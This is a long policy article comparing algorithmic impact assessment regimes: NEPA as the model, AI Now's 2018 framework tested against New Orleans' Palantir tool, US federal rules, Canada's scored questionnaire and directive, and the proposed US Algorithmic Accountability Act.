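# Algorithmic impact assessments outside the European Union

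## Regulating by procedure, and AI Now's 2018 framework for public agencies

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a documented examination of how an automated decision system is likely to affect people, with a plan for dealing with those effects. An automated decision system is software or a statistical model that makes decisions or helps an official or manager make them, for example about how risky a defendant is, which teachers perform badly, or where the police should patrol. The organisation that wants the system usually does the assessment itself, before the system is used. Researchers in the United States developed the idea in 2017 and 2018. Canada has imposed a related duty on its federal departments since 2019, and members of the US Congress have proposed one for large companies.

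Duties of this sort are procedural regulation, which is law that sets the steps an organisation must follow in making a decision but leaves the outcome to the organisation. An ordinary pollution limit caps the sulphur a factory may release, whereas a procedural rule would require the owner to measure the sulphur, publish the figure and consider cleaner methods, but the owner could then continue as before. The value of such a rule depends on what people do with the information, and the United States has more than fifty years of experience with one such law.

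### The environmental impact statement

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on January 1, 1970. NEPA requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it builds, funds or approves a project with significant environmental effects. The statement has to compare the reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing, and discuss ways to reduce the damage. The agency circulates a draft and takes comments before deciding.

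A case about a ski resort showed how little the statute demands of the decision itself. In 1978 a company asked the US Forest Service for a permit to build on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) describes the study that followed, which ran to almost 150 pages and 12 appendices and compared five levels of development, from none to 16 lifts and 10,500 skiers at a time. The Forest Service predicted that smoke and traffic from new building in the valley would push the air below state standards unless someone intervened. It expected 31 of the 75 native species it looked at to decline, and it expected the area to lose a pair of spotted owls. It suggested remedies for the air, many of which depended on the county government, and described its proposed remedies as merely conceptual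 before approving the permit.

Opponents sued, and a federal appeals court agreed with them, ruling that NEPA required agencies to repair the harm and therefore to include a full repair plan in every statement. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. It held that the Forest Service had to discuss remedies in enough detail to show that it had weighed the consequences fairly, but that NEPA did not require it to adopt any of them. An agency could therefore go ahead with a project even if it knew the owls would be lost. According to the official summary of the ruling, NEPA is meant to prevent "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

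The duty still had force, because a court could cancel an approval that rested on a poor statement. A second ruling, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), weakened that threat. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, based on a statement more than 3,600 pages long. An appeals court threw out the statement and the approval, mainly because the board had said too little about the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court sided with the board, describing NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in the majority opinion, which the law firm Rieders Travis reprints in *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*.

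Judges now owe agencies "substantial deference" on what a statement covers, how detailed it is and which alternatives it considers, and should intervene only when a choice falls outside a "zone of reasonableness". Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), a commentary on the school's climate law blog, presents this as a modest tightening. Three of the eight justices reached the same result without any special deference, because they found that the board had no legal power to refuse a railway because of its cargo. The commentary adds that agencies already won most of these cases, and cites a count in which only one NEPA decision in 450 went to court between 2001 and 2013. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, see a larger change and welcome it. In their view, some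 lower courts had turned a purely procedural duty into a way to block construction. The two accounts are compatible, because lawsuits were rare but could delay a project for years even when opponents could not win on its merits. The board approved the railway in December 2021, and construction had not started when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025.

Legal theorists call rules of this type "reflexive." In *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), Gunther Teubner used the term for law that shapes the procedures through which other people reach outcomes but gives up responsibility for the outcomes themselves. His example is contract law, where a reflexive rule evens out the two sides' bargaining power and then lets them agree to whatever terms they like.

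### Selbst's proposal for the police

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst extended the impact statement from environmental law to software. His article *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2018), which other researchers were already discussing in 2017, proposed that police departments write an "algorithmic impact statement" before they adopt predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. A department would compare the available tools with one another and with having no tool, assess whether each works and whom it burdens, and publish a draft for comment.

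One of Selbst's two reasons for choosing a procedure over a ban or a standard was that little was known about predictive policing tools. Police departments bought them without studying them and had no incentive, in their budgets or their duties, to learn more. Two rigorous evaluations existed, from Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, and neither found any benefit over ordinary policing.

His other reason was that people disagree about what the law should aim to achieve. He imagined a city that is 33% Black, where an accurate police list of people likely to be involved in shootings is 45% Black. Some people will say that the list merely reflects the facts, while others will find it intolerable to send still more police after Black residents, however accurate the list is. Legislators who banned "discriminatory" software would have to choose between these views, whereas a procedural law lets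 each town debate the question with the figures available. Selbst admitted that, as with the ski resort, a department determined to discriminate could complete the statement and carry on.

He also acknowledged that his model, NEPA, has a mixed record. Scholars credit it with making every federal agency routinely consider environmental concerns and with steering officials away from the most damaging options. Critics call it slow, expensive and toothless. They say that agencies can too easily avoid writing a full environmental impact statement, and that the analysis in a finished statement is not updated after approval.

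### AI Now's process, with New Orleans as the test

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, turned the idea into a general process for government. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) borrowed openly from NEPA and mentioned Selbst's proposal as a companion to theirs. Their framework covers only public agencies. They contrasted it with data protection assessments under EU law, which organisations need not publish and which give outside researchers no role.

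AI Now's framework could be tested on the New Orleans police's use of a platform from the data analysis company Palantir to predict crime. Palantir had provided the platform free of charge under an agreement from February 2012. The news site The Verge exposed the secret use on 27 February 2018, and Quartz, in its report on the AI Now proposal, said it had lasted six years.

AI Now's process begins before an agency commits to a system, and it applies however the agency acquires it. That rule would have mattered a good deal in New Orleans, where the system was a gift. When a city buys software, it normally holds a competition and signs a contract that other offices check. A gift is much less visible, and the City Council had little chance to notice this one. Reisman and colleagues list other acquisitions that bypassed the usual checks. Seattle's police acquired a surveillance drone through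 a federal grant, and private police foundations paid for surveillance technology in New York and Los Angeles.

The agency's first task is to publish its own definition of "automated decision system". It must do so at least once, even if it believes it has no such system, so that outsiders can see what the definition leaves out. AI Now concedes that writing the definition is difficult, because one that is too broad would require an AIA for an official who runs a spell-checker over her meeting notes, while one that is too narrow would leave out the software that assigns children to schools. It would let each agency write a definition for its own field and let the public dispute it. AI Now warns that a definition built around the profiling of individuals, as in EU law, would miss policing tools that rank places, and it wants the "system" to include the people who feed the software and act on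 what it produces. A New Orleans definition that covered forecasts about both people and places would have included the Palantir tool. Even a narrower definition would have been on the public record, where a council member could have asked about it.

The next step is public notice, in which the agency lists each existing and proposed system with its purpose, reach, internal rules for use and timetable. This is the earliest step at which New Orleans could have stopped the tool, and the events of 2018 suggest that notice might have been enough. Within about two weeks of the article in The Verge, the mayor's office said the city would not renew the agreement, although no regulator had intervened and nobody had done an audit. Still, it is easier to let an agreement lapse after a scandal than to turn down free software beforehand, and nobody can say how the 2012 council would have reacted to a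 routine entry in a list.

Like the New Orleans example, a set of public records requests from the University of Maryland supports the case for notice. Staff and students there asked all fifty states whether they used software to score the risk posed by criminal defendants. The answers varied too much to compare easily, and in some offices the students had to explain to officials what a criminal justice algorithm was.

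The agency then assesses the system itself for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities. It talks to those communities before any formal consultation and explains how it will correct any problems. It writes a detailed version of the assessment for experts and a summary for everyone else. Reisman and colleagues ask it to consider both harms that deny people a resource, as when a lender refuses mortgages across a whole postal district, and harms that demean a group, as when Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They expect agencies to find social harms hard to assess, and point to Corpus Christi, Texas, where an environmental assessment for a highway did not predict that the road would further isolate a historically Black neighbourhood. The residents won a settlement of several million dollars.

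In New Orleans, the police would have had to explain in writing why the tool would do the city's neighbourhoods more good than harm. The department that wanted the tool would therefore have written the case for it. This is the weakest point in any self-assessment, and most of the remaining steps exist to make up for it.

Alongside the self-assessment, the agency publishes a plan for letting outside researchers examine the system soon after it goes live (AI Now suggests within six months). The researchers often don't need the source code, because inputs, outputs and a record of past decisions will show patterns that no single case reveals. For instance, an explanation of one street stop in New York would not have shown that over 80% of the people police stopped were Black or Latino men. The agency keeps a public log of who has access, and the affected communities can propose researchers they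 trust.

Trade secrecy is the first of two conceded difficulties that arise at this point. Reisman and colleagues reply that a company may have secrets, but these hardly include the existence of a system, its purpose or the results of the agency's assessment. They say the agency should settle the matter before it signs, while it can still walk away, and should make the vendor give up any claim to secrecy over tests of accuracy and bias. They hope vendors will then compete to be open. This is more plausible in a competitive tender than in New Orleans, where no vendors were competing for a sale and the police had little reason to press a donor.

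The other difficulty is paying for outside scrutiny. It can become unpaid work for researchers and for the communities that the system affects, but auditors paid by an agency may come to adopt its views. AI Now suggests an independent oversight office similar to an inspector general, funds to compensate outside auditors, and support for community boards that review research proposals. All of these need a legislature willing to fund them, and without that money outsiders could have access to systems that they cannot afford to examine.

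The public then comments on the whole package or on each part in turn. In New Orleans, this step would have let residents ask the police for evidence that the tool worked, or demand that outsiders examine it before the police first used it.

The next step is a right to challenge, which Reisman and colleagues include to address the worry that agencies will treat an AIA as a box to tick. Members of the public can go to an oversight body or to court if an agency hides a system, accepts an excessive claim of secrecy or writes a careless assessment. Reisman and colleagues also want the public to be able to prevent the use of a system that "fails to benefit affected communities". This is a test of the outcome, which NEPA, their model, does not contain. A judge who followed *Robertson* would ask whether the New Orleans police had studied the tool properly, and would let them keep it if they had.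 A judge who gave the police the deference of *Seven County* would not examine even the study closely. So a legislature that wanted this step to stop a harmful but well-documented system would have to write the outcome test into the statute. Reisman and colleagues do not explain how a court should decide whether a community benefits, the question on which Selbst expected people to disagree.

Finally, the agency renews the assessment on a fixed schedule, for example every two years, with a new round of comment and another chance to challenge it. If nothing important has changed, a brief update is enough. Renewal addresses the old complaint that an environmental statement fixes the analysis at one point in time. On a two-year schedule, a tool adopted in New Orleans in 2012 would have been reassessed in 2014 and 2016, by which time critics could have cited the disappointing evaluations from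 Shreveport and Chicago.

### What New York City and the federal government adopted

New York City was working on the problem before AI Now published its framework. Local Law 49 of 2018 created a task force to recommend how the city should handle agencies' automated decision systems. The task force reported in November 2019, and the mayor responded with an executive order creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer. Local Law 35 of 2022 then required agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they had used, for a list that the city publishes. The list is a form of the public notice AI Now proposed, but it comes after agencies have started using the tools. The 2022 law leaves out AI Now's self-assessment, researcher access, comment period and right to challenge. Under a law like this, the Palantir tool would have been disclosed after about a year instead of six.

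In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which tells federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI and inventory their AI uses every year. According to *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the label covers systems whose outputs materially affect people's rights, services or safety, or sensitive federal resources. It replaces the separate rights and safety categories used under Biden. The safeguards include testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a written impact assessment. In the assessment, the agency describes the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the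 agency who did not help build the system must review it.

Compared with AI Now's list, the memorandum keeps the self-assessment and adds an internal reviewer. It keeps a version of notice, through the inventories, and of renewal, since agencies must plan for reassessment. It also says that people harmed by a decision should be able to appeal it. It weakens the public consultation requirement, asking agencies to consult only where appropriate. The memorandum drops the public's right to challenge a poor assessment and the plan for outside researchers, and an agency need not publish the assessment for comment before it starts using the system. The result is close to the arrangement AI Now feared, in which the agency both writes and judges the assessment.

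Agencies' chief AI officers also have mixed instructions. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes them as change agents and advocates for AI, but also makes them responsible for reducing the risks of high-impact systems. The Federation of American Scientists expects uneven results because agencies must now build more of their own safeguards, and those with small budgets may struggle even where their tools burden poor or marginalised people most.

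Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. For its news report *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 of them how they had fared. Some had met the requirements, while others, including the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, were lagging behind. Others had reclassified some of their uses, which they were entitled to do. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, confirms that each agency decides for itself whether a hiring tool counts as high-impact. Some of the new labels may well be right, but an agency that decides its tool is not high-impact escapes the assessment altogether. The memorandum left out parts of AI Now's framework, including its remedy for this problem, a published definition that outsiders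 can dispute before the agency acts on it.

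## Canada's Directive and its scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have less freedom than US agencies to decide which of their systems need an assessment. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration, has issued a single Directive on Automated Decision-Making for all departments. The accompanying questionnaire, Canada's AIA tool, turns a department's answers into a score. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, and that level determines which safeguards the department must apply.

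*Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026), a legal commentary in French, traces the idea for Canada's directive to a white paper that Michael Karlin, a Treasury Board employee, published in the summer of 2017. Karlin began drafting the directive in public that October, with help from experts in several countries. It took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply.

### Who needs an assessment, and when

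The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the Canada Revenue Agency and Invest in Canada as exempt because of their founding statutes. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, but the civilian Department of National Defence is not. The directive imposes no duties on private companies, and a federal bill to regulate their AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in 2025.

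An institution must assess any system that makes or supports an "administrative decision", meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a benefit, admitting a traveller to Canada, approving a drug and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The technology can be a neural network or a few hand-written rules, as long as it replaces or assists human judgement. A program that only checks whether an applicant is 18, the age set by regulation, does not count. An experiment that affects no real clients does not count either, but a small pilot with real clients does. The directive excludes systems that predate April 2020, unless the department has since changed them significantly. It also excludes national security systems, but the government asks departments to comply as far as they safely can.

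The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, guidance last updated on 28 May 2026, tells departments to fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The second time, they confirm that the answers describe the system they built. A senior official approves the final version, and the department publishes it on the government's open data portal before the system goes live. The department then reviews the answers on a schedule it chooses, and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

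The secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance and also helps departments answer the questions. The Treasury Board also approves departments' funding, which gives it a strong means of enforcing the directive if it chooses to. Members of the public have much less power. Mabkhout points out that the directive itself offers no remedy to people whose cases go through these systems. They can contest a decision, and the department must tell them how. AI Now proposed a public comment period and a right to challenge assessments, but the directive has no equivalent of either. Mabkhout expects that only the responsible assistant deputy minister would be held accountable for a breach, and only if someone chose to impose a sanction.

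### How the score works

The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data carry the most, at 55 points, and those about the system's impact on people, such as on their rights, health and finances, carry 52. The other 62 points cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions about mitigation are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as data quality checks, audit trails, an appeals process and privacy protection.

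If the department has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. It then expresses the score as a percentage of 169. A result of up to 25% means Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% means Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% means Level III (high), and 76% or more means Level IV (very high).

Take a system with 90 risk points, or 53%, which makes it Level III. Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so the department needs 62 mitigation points to earn the deduction. If it has 61, the system stays at Level III. If it has 62, the score falls to 76.5, which is 45% of 169, and the system drops to Level II. (One could also read the rule as taking off 15 percentage points. That would leave 38%, which is still Level II.)

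The deduction is all or nothing, so a department with 61 mitigation points gets no more credit than a department with none. Departments fill in the questionnaire twice, so a team that finishes the design phase with 61 points knows that one more measure will lower its impact level. This may be a useful incentive, since the extra measure could protect people, but the team can choose the cheapest one. It can even skip consultation entirely, because the other mitigation questions offer 67 points and it needs only 62. The deduction also applies at the top of the scale, where a system with 140 risk points, or 83%, drops from Level IV to Level III.

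The instruction for unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it means that not knowing the answer to a risk question can lower the risk score. Suppose the team with the 90-point system does not know the answers to questions that would have added six of those points. It records 84 points, just under 50%, and reaches Level II without any mitigation points. The second round should fill some of these gaps, because a team knows more about a finished system than a planned one, and the department must be ready to produce evidence for its answers. Still, giving unknown answers to risk questions the highest score would have given the team a reason to find the answers.

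### What each level requires

The peer review row in the table below comes from the Government of Canada's current *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other rows follow the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the directive's fourth regular review that preceded the 2025 text now in force. The draft is unclear about where the fuller explanation begins, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), an overview for people commenting on the changes, places it at Levels III and IV.

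| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, with separate reports |
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As Level I | Notice also directs people to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | As Level I | Also an individual explanation of any refusal or regulatory action | As Level III |
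| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff monitor quality and can override it | As Level I | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

The requirements increase most between Level II and Level III. Suppose the 90-point system handles applications for a benefit. At Level III, an officer has to make the final decision, and a refused applicant learns the main factors behind the software's output and how the officer used it. Staff who work with the system also need recurring training that covers its technical side. At Level II, the software can refuse an applicant by itself. She can read a general account of how it works, and she gets whatever reasons the ordinary law already entitles her to. The 62nd mitigation point can determine which level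 applies, and the department may have earned it for something unrelated, such as better privacy protection.

Even where the directive requires a human decision-maker, that person is an imperfect safeguard. People tend to treat a computer's output as neutral and scientific, and Mabkhout objects that the directive does not address this tendency. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends would still satisfy the rule that a person must decide.

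Peer review is the main outside check on the self-assessment. Reviewers first compare the department's answers with its documents to confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy, they are supposed to stop until the department has dealt with it. This gives them a chance to catch a risk question that the department scored low for lack of information. But the department chooses the reviewers and can reject their recommendations. It may also pay them, although the Government of Canada treats payment as a possible conflict of interest that reviewers must disclose. Level I systems need no peer review, so no outside expert has to check whether a system at that level belongs there.

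### National Defence's hiring tool

These safeguards apply only if a department accepts that its system is in scope. In 2021 National Defence held that a hiring tool was outside the directive because the tool did not make the final decision.

Later changes have ruled out that argument. The 2021 text covered only services to clients outside the government, which gave departments another possible reason to leave out some of their personnel decisions. The Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* proposed adding internal services. The directive now covers any system in live use that makes an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client, and the government's scope guide confirms that this protects federal employees as well as the public. A system is in scope even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the guide. The guide's examples include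 an AI résumé-screening tool that selects candidates for interview, so National Defence would now have to assess such a tool. However, departments still apply these rules to themselves.

### The officials' case for the tool

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says the questionnaire helps departments understand and manage a system's risks while they can still change the design. The safeguards increase with the risk, so a minor system needs fewer than one that could do irreversible harm. The secretariat recommends that people with different expertise answer the questions together, and it tells departments to involve their lawyers, privacy officers and diversity specialists. It developed the questionnaire in public and lets anyone reuse it.

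A fixed set of questions leaves less room for vague assurances than an essay does, and it is quicker to complete than a US environmental impact statement, which can run to thousands of pages. Mabkhout, who is critical of the directive in other respects, credits it with making federal institutions more consistent in how they adopt these systems. These arguments concern how departments prepare, not how often an assessment has led a department to change or abandon a system.

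Officials have also acknowledged gaps. One aim of the fourth review was to "increase and verify" compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve and submit a summary of how each system meets the directive before it launches. The secretariat would publish a yearly overview of these summaries. It also proposed new questions, including whether any variable in a system could stand in for a protected characteristic such as race, and how badly the system could affect people it wrongly includes or overlooks. The questionnaire has grown from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in late 2024 to 65 and 41 now.

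In the same review, officials asked for views on banning some uses outright, such as police action against individuals based only on a predicted probability of crime. Such a ban would go beyond procedural regulation, because documenting the system well would not make a banned use permissible.

### What departments have published

Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, and Mabkhout counted 32 in her April 2026 commentary. The federal AI register, a public list first published in November 2025, contains more than 400 systems. Mabkhout compares the two numbers and concludes that the directive has had a fairly limited effect so far, though she accepts that it does not cover every system on the register.

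The two numbers cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate, and a study of the register helps to explain why. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 institutions. They counted features such as each system's status, developer and use of personal information. They also coded the written descriptions for information about the software, the administrative routines around it and the judgement that staff exercise.

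Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems in the register were for internal use. Many of these search documents, summarise text or transcribe recordings, tasks that are often unrelated to any decision about a person. About 44% of the systems were still in development and 39% were in production. The register also includes systems from the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive does not bind. An internal tool can still fall under the directive if it helps officers decide cases. One such tool highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. None of the register fields that Das and colleagues list shows whether a system falls under the directive or has an assessment, so readers would have to work that out for each entry.

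Almost a quarter of the entries also do not specify what data the system uses. Few explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise a mistake, and many do not mention that errors are possible. For example, the entry for a tool that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers emphasises how well the tool verifies them, but does not discuss poor images or new kinds of fraud. Das and colleagues conclude that the register provides "visibility without contestability". Their evidence is short official descriptions, which cannot establish that staff lack training or that the tools work badly, but do show that the register is no substitute for an assessment, in which a department has to answer questions about data quality, bias and appeals.

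A published assessment can still fail to show people how they were judged. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied a system that Canada's immigration department uses to sort overseas applications for temporary resident visas by risk. They compared the system's assessment, and a peer review by the federal National Research Council, with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents emphasise transparency, but applicants could not tell how the department had judged them, so they compared their cases to try to work out the criteria. The documents also describe a uniform procedure, while applicants' experiences varied with their position in the international system of visas and borders.

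The third mismatch is that the assessment did not adequately capture delay and uncertainty, which were serious burdens in themselves for applicants. Canada's AIA tool has questions about how long the effects of a decision last, which is different from how long someone waits for the decision. Fixed questions can easily miss a harm that their writers did not think of, and the research institute Data & Society had criticised the use of questionnaires in 2021.

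People who post about their visas on Reddit may well have had more trouble than most, and the discussions cover Canadian immigration in general. The comparison therefore cannot show that the sorting system caused the delays and refusals applicants described. It is better evidence about the explanations, since applicants still relied on one another's guesses after the department published its assessment.

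Das and colleagues also describe a separate tool, Chinook, which immigration officers have used since 2018 to condense visa files. Lawyers complained that the resulting refusals were generic and seemed unconnected to the evidence applicants had sent. The department replied that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and does not make decisions. Under the current scope guide, a new tool would not be exempt on those grounds, because the directive covers simple software and systems that summarise a client's information for an officer. Chinook itself could be exempt because it was in use before April 2020, so the department would have to assess it only after a significant change.

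## Duties on companies: the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act and enacted laws

Canada's directive does not bind private lenders, landlords or employers. In the United States, Democrats in Congress have been trying since 2019 to pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require large companies to assess their automated decision systems. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the latest Senate version, S. 2164, on 25 June 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, 2025). Representative Yvette Clarke of New York introduced the House bill, H.R. 5511, on 19 September, according to Congress's record.

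The bill leaves much of the detail to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC would have two years to write regulations, which would take effect two years later, so companies might not have to assess anything until four years after the bill became law.

### Who would have to assess what

A hypothetical mortgage lender with receipts of $80 million a year uses a scoring tool, bought from a small software firm, to predict whether applicants will repay. Its loan officers usually follow the score.

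The lender is a "covered entity", the bill's term for a company that has the duty. A company that uses software in critical decisions is covered if its receipts average more than $50 million a year, its equity is worth more than $250 million, or it uses identifying information about more than a million people, households or devices to build or run such systems. It is also covered if a company that meets one of these tests controls it. The software firm is covered too. For a firm that sells a tool for larger companies' critical decisions, the thresholds are only $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity. The bill applies only to companies under the FTC's jurisdiction, so a bank using the same tool would have no duty under it.

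The bill defines a critical decision as one that significantly affects a person's access to certain services or opportunities, or the cost or terms of that access. It lists education, employment, essential utilities (including internet access and transport), family planning, financial services (including mortgage lending), health care, housing and legal services. The FTC could add others of similar importance.

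The Senate text separates the software from the "augmented critical decision process" in which a company uses it. When a lender uses scoring software, the firm that makes the software has to assess its tool, and the lender has to assess the whole process, including what its officers do with the score. AI Now's framework for public agencies was equally broad.

### The lender's assessment

The lender first describes how officers judged applications before they had the tool, the known problems with that method and what the tool is supposed to improve. It documents where the tool's data came from, how representative they are and what alternatives it considered. It also examines privacy and security, and considers whether some uses of the tool should be prohibited.

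The lender then tests the tool's performance, in trials and in real use, and looks for differences by race, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics, alone or in combination. It only has to check characteristics it has information on, and it must explain any method it used to infer them, for example from ZIP codes. Suppose the lender finds that the tool would have rejected 12% of the white borrowers and 20% of the Black borrowers who repaid their past loans. If the tool ignored how long applicants had lived at their current address, the gap would shrink from eight percentage points to three, but the lender would make more bad loans.

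A housing group that the lender consulted recommends leaving out the address data. The lender keeps the data, so it has to record the recommendation and its reasons for rejecting it. The lender also has to identify the likely harm, document its efforts to reduce that harm, and justify whatever harm remains, including why it cannot serve its purpose in another way.

The regulations would also require the lender to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" any likely harm this serious. This goes further than NEPA, which does not require agencies to adopt remedies. Still, an attempt can fail, and the bill's record-keeping rules are written on the assumption that companies will leave some harms in place. The FTC would have to decide how hard a lender must try.

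The bill requires almost everything in the assessment only "to the extent possible". A company that cannot meet a requirement must record why. Sometimes it will have a good reason, such as a vendor that will not explain its software or demographic data too sensitive to collect, but companies could also come to use the phrase as a routine excuse.

### What the regulator and the public see

The lender would send the FTC a summary report before it starts using a new system, and another every year. It would not need the FTC's approval. The FTC would publish a small part of each report in a searchable public repository, updated every quarter. The table shows the minimum information each audience would receive.

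| What the lender has recorded | In the report to the FTC | In the public repository |
|---|---|---|
| Its name and the decision it uses the tool for | Yes | Yes |
| Sources of the data | Yes | Where possible |
| Measures used to judge performance | Yes | Only the type of measure, where possible |
| Test results, including the racial gap | Yes | No |
| Likely harms and steps taken to reduce them | Yes | No |
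| Reasons for leaving a harm in place | No | No |
| The housing group's rejected recommendation | No | No |
| Applicants' complaints and appeals | No | No |
| How applicants can contest a decision | Yes, if there is a way | A link, if there is one |

The FTC would therefore know about the eight-point gap and know that the lender had consulted the housing group. It would not automatically learn that the group had suggested a way to narrow the gap, or why the lender had refused. Under the bill, a company would not have to disclose anything from the assessment beyond the summary report. The FTC could require more information in the reports if it considered that information essential to protecting consumers, and it would keep its existing powers to investigate.

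An applicant who looked up the lender would learn that it uses a software tool to decide on mortgages, roughly what data went into the tool, and perhaps where to appeal, but not that the tool rejects creditworthy Black borrowers more often. She would not find this in the FTC's annual report either, because it covers only general trends and anonymised lessons.

She might not know that the lender had used the tool on her application. The bill requires the lender to assess whether it gives clear notice and a way to opt out, but does not require it to offer either. This fits poorly with an aim listed by Rep. Yvette Clarke's office (2025), to empower consumers to make informed choices about automated decisions. The repository would help people who thought to search it, but would probably be more useful to journalists and researchers comparing many lenders.

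### Staff and enforcement

The FTC would need staff who can understand the reports. The bill would create a Bureau of Technology, led by a chief technologist, and require the FTC's chair to appoint at least 50 people to it within two years. They could be engineers, statisticians, designers, social scientists or civil rights specialists. The chair could also hire 25 more people for consumer protection enforcement. The bill authorises the money for this, but Congress would have to appropriate it separately.

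A company that broke the rules would face the same penalties as one that violated an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their states' residents, normally after notifying the FTC, which could join the case. The bill gives individuals no right to sue over a missing or careless assessment. It also leaves state and local laws in place, so a state could require more of companies.

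Other federal agencies with authority over a type of decision would receive the summary reports in confidence. For the lender, this could matter more than the penalties in the Algorithmic Accountability Act itself. The bill does not prohibit discrimination, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already forbids lenders to discriminate by race, so a regulator could use the reported gap as a reason to investigate.

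### How the bill has changed, and where it stands

The 2019 bill gave outsiders much less information. When Wyden (2019) introduced it in the Senate, he said it would make companies check sensitive algorithms for bias and correct any problems they found. Companies could decide whether to publish the results. The bill also defined high-risk systems partly by the data they used, so software that handled information about race or gender identity could be covered regardless of the decision it was used to make.

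The 2022 version of the bill centred on critical decisions and summary reports, terms that *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* (Sen. Tammy Baldwin's office, 2022) lists among its definitions. It also proposed a Bureau of Technology (Hendrix, *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act*, 2022). When the sponsors tried again in 2023, *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Sen. Ron Wyden's office, 2023) emphasised that the bill would apply to generative AI.

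The two 2025 texts have the same size thresholds, repository and enforcement, according to Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, an unofficial summary of the House bill. They differ mainly in what counts as a system. The Senate bill covers any software or process whose computed result serves as a basis for a decision. The House bill uses a single term, "covered algorithm", for processes that use machine learning, AI or similar techniques. If the lender replaced its tool with a simple points table in a spreadsheet, the Senate bill would still apply, but the lender could argue that it had no covered algorithm under the House bill.

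Neither bill has advanced. In early September 2026, LegiScan's tracking page for the Senate bill, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), showed eight sponsors and no action since the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee. In late August, LegiScan's page for the House bill showed 31 sponsors and the same lack of progress. All the sponsors are Democrats. Unless enacted, both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to introduce the Act for a fifth time. The 2019 Senate bill lapsed this way, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) lists it as "Introduced - Dead".

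### A bill that adds a ban

Clarke introduced a more demanding bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), on 2 December 2025. LegiScan's *US HB6356* (2025) lists an identical Senate bill from the same day. AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the bill, shows that it requires assessments and bans discriminatory uses of algorithms. The bill also extends beyond the Algorithmic Accountability Act to areas such as policing, immigration, elections and government benefits. Its definitions of developer and deployer set no minimum size.

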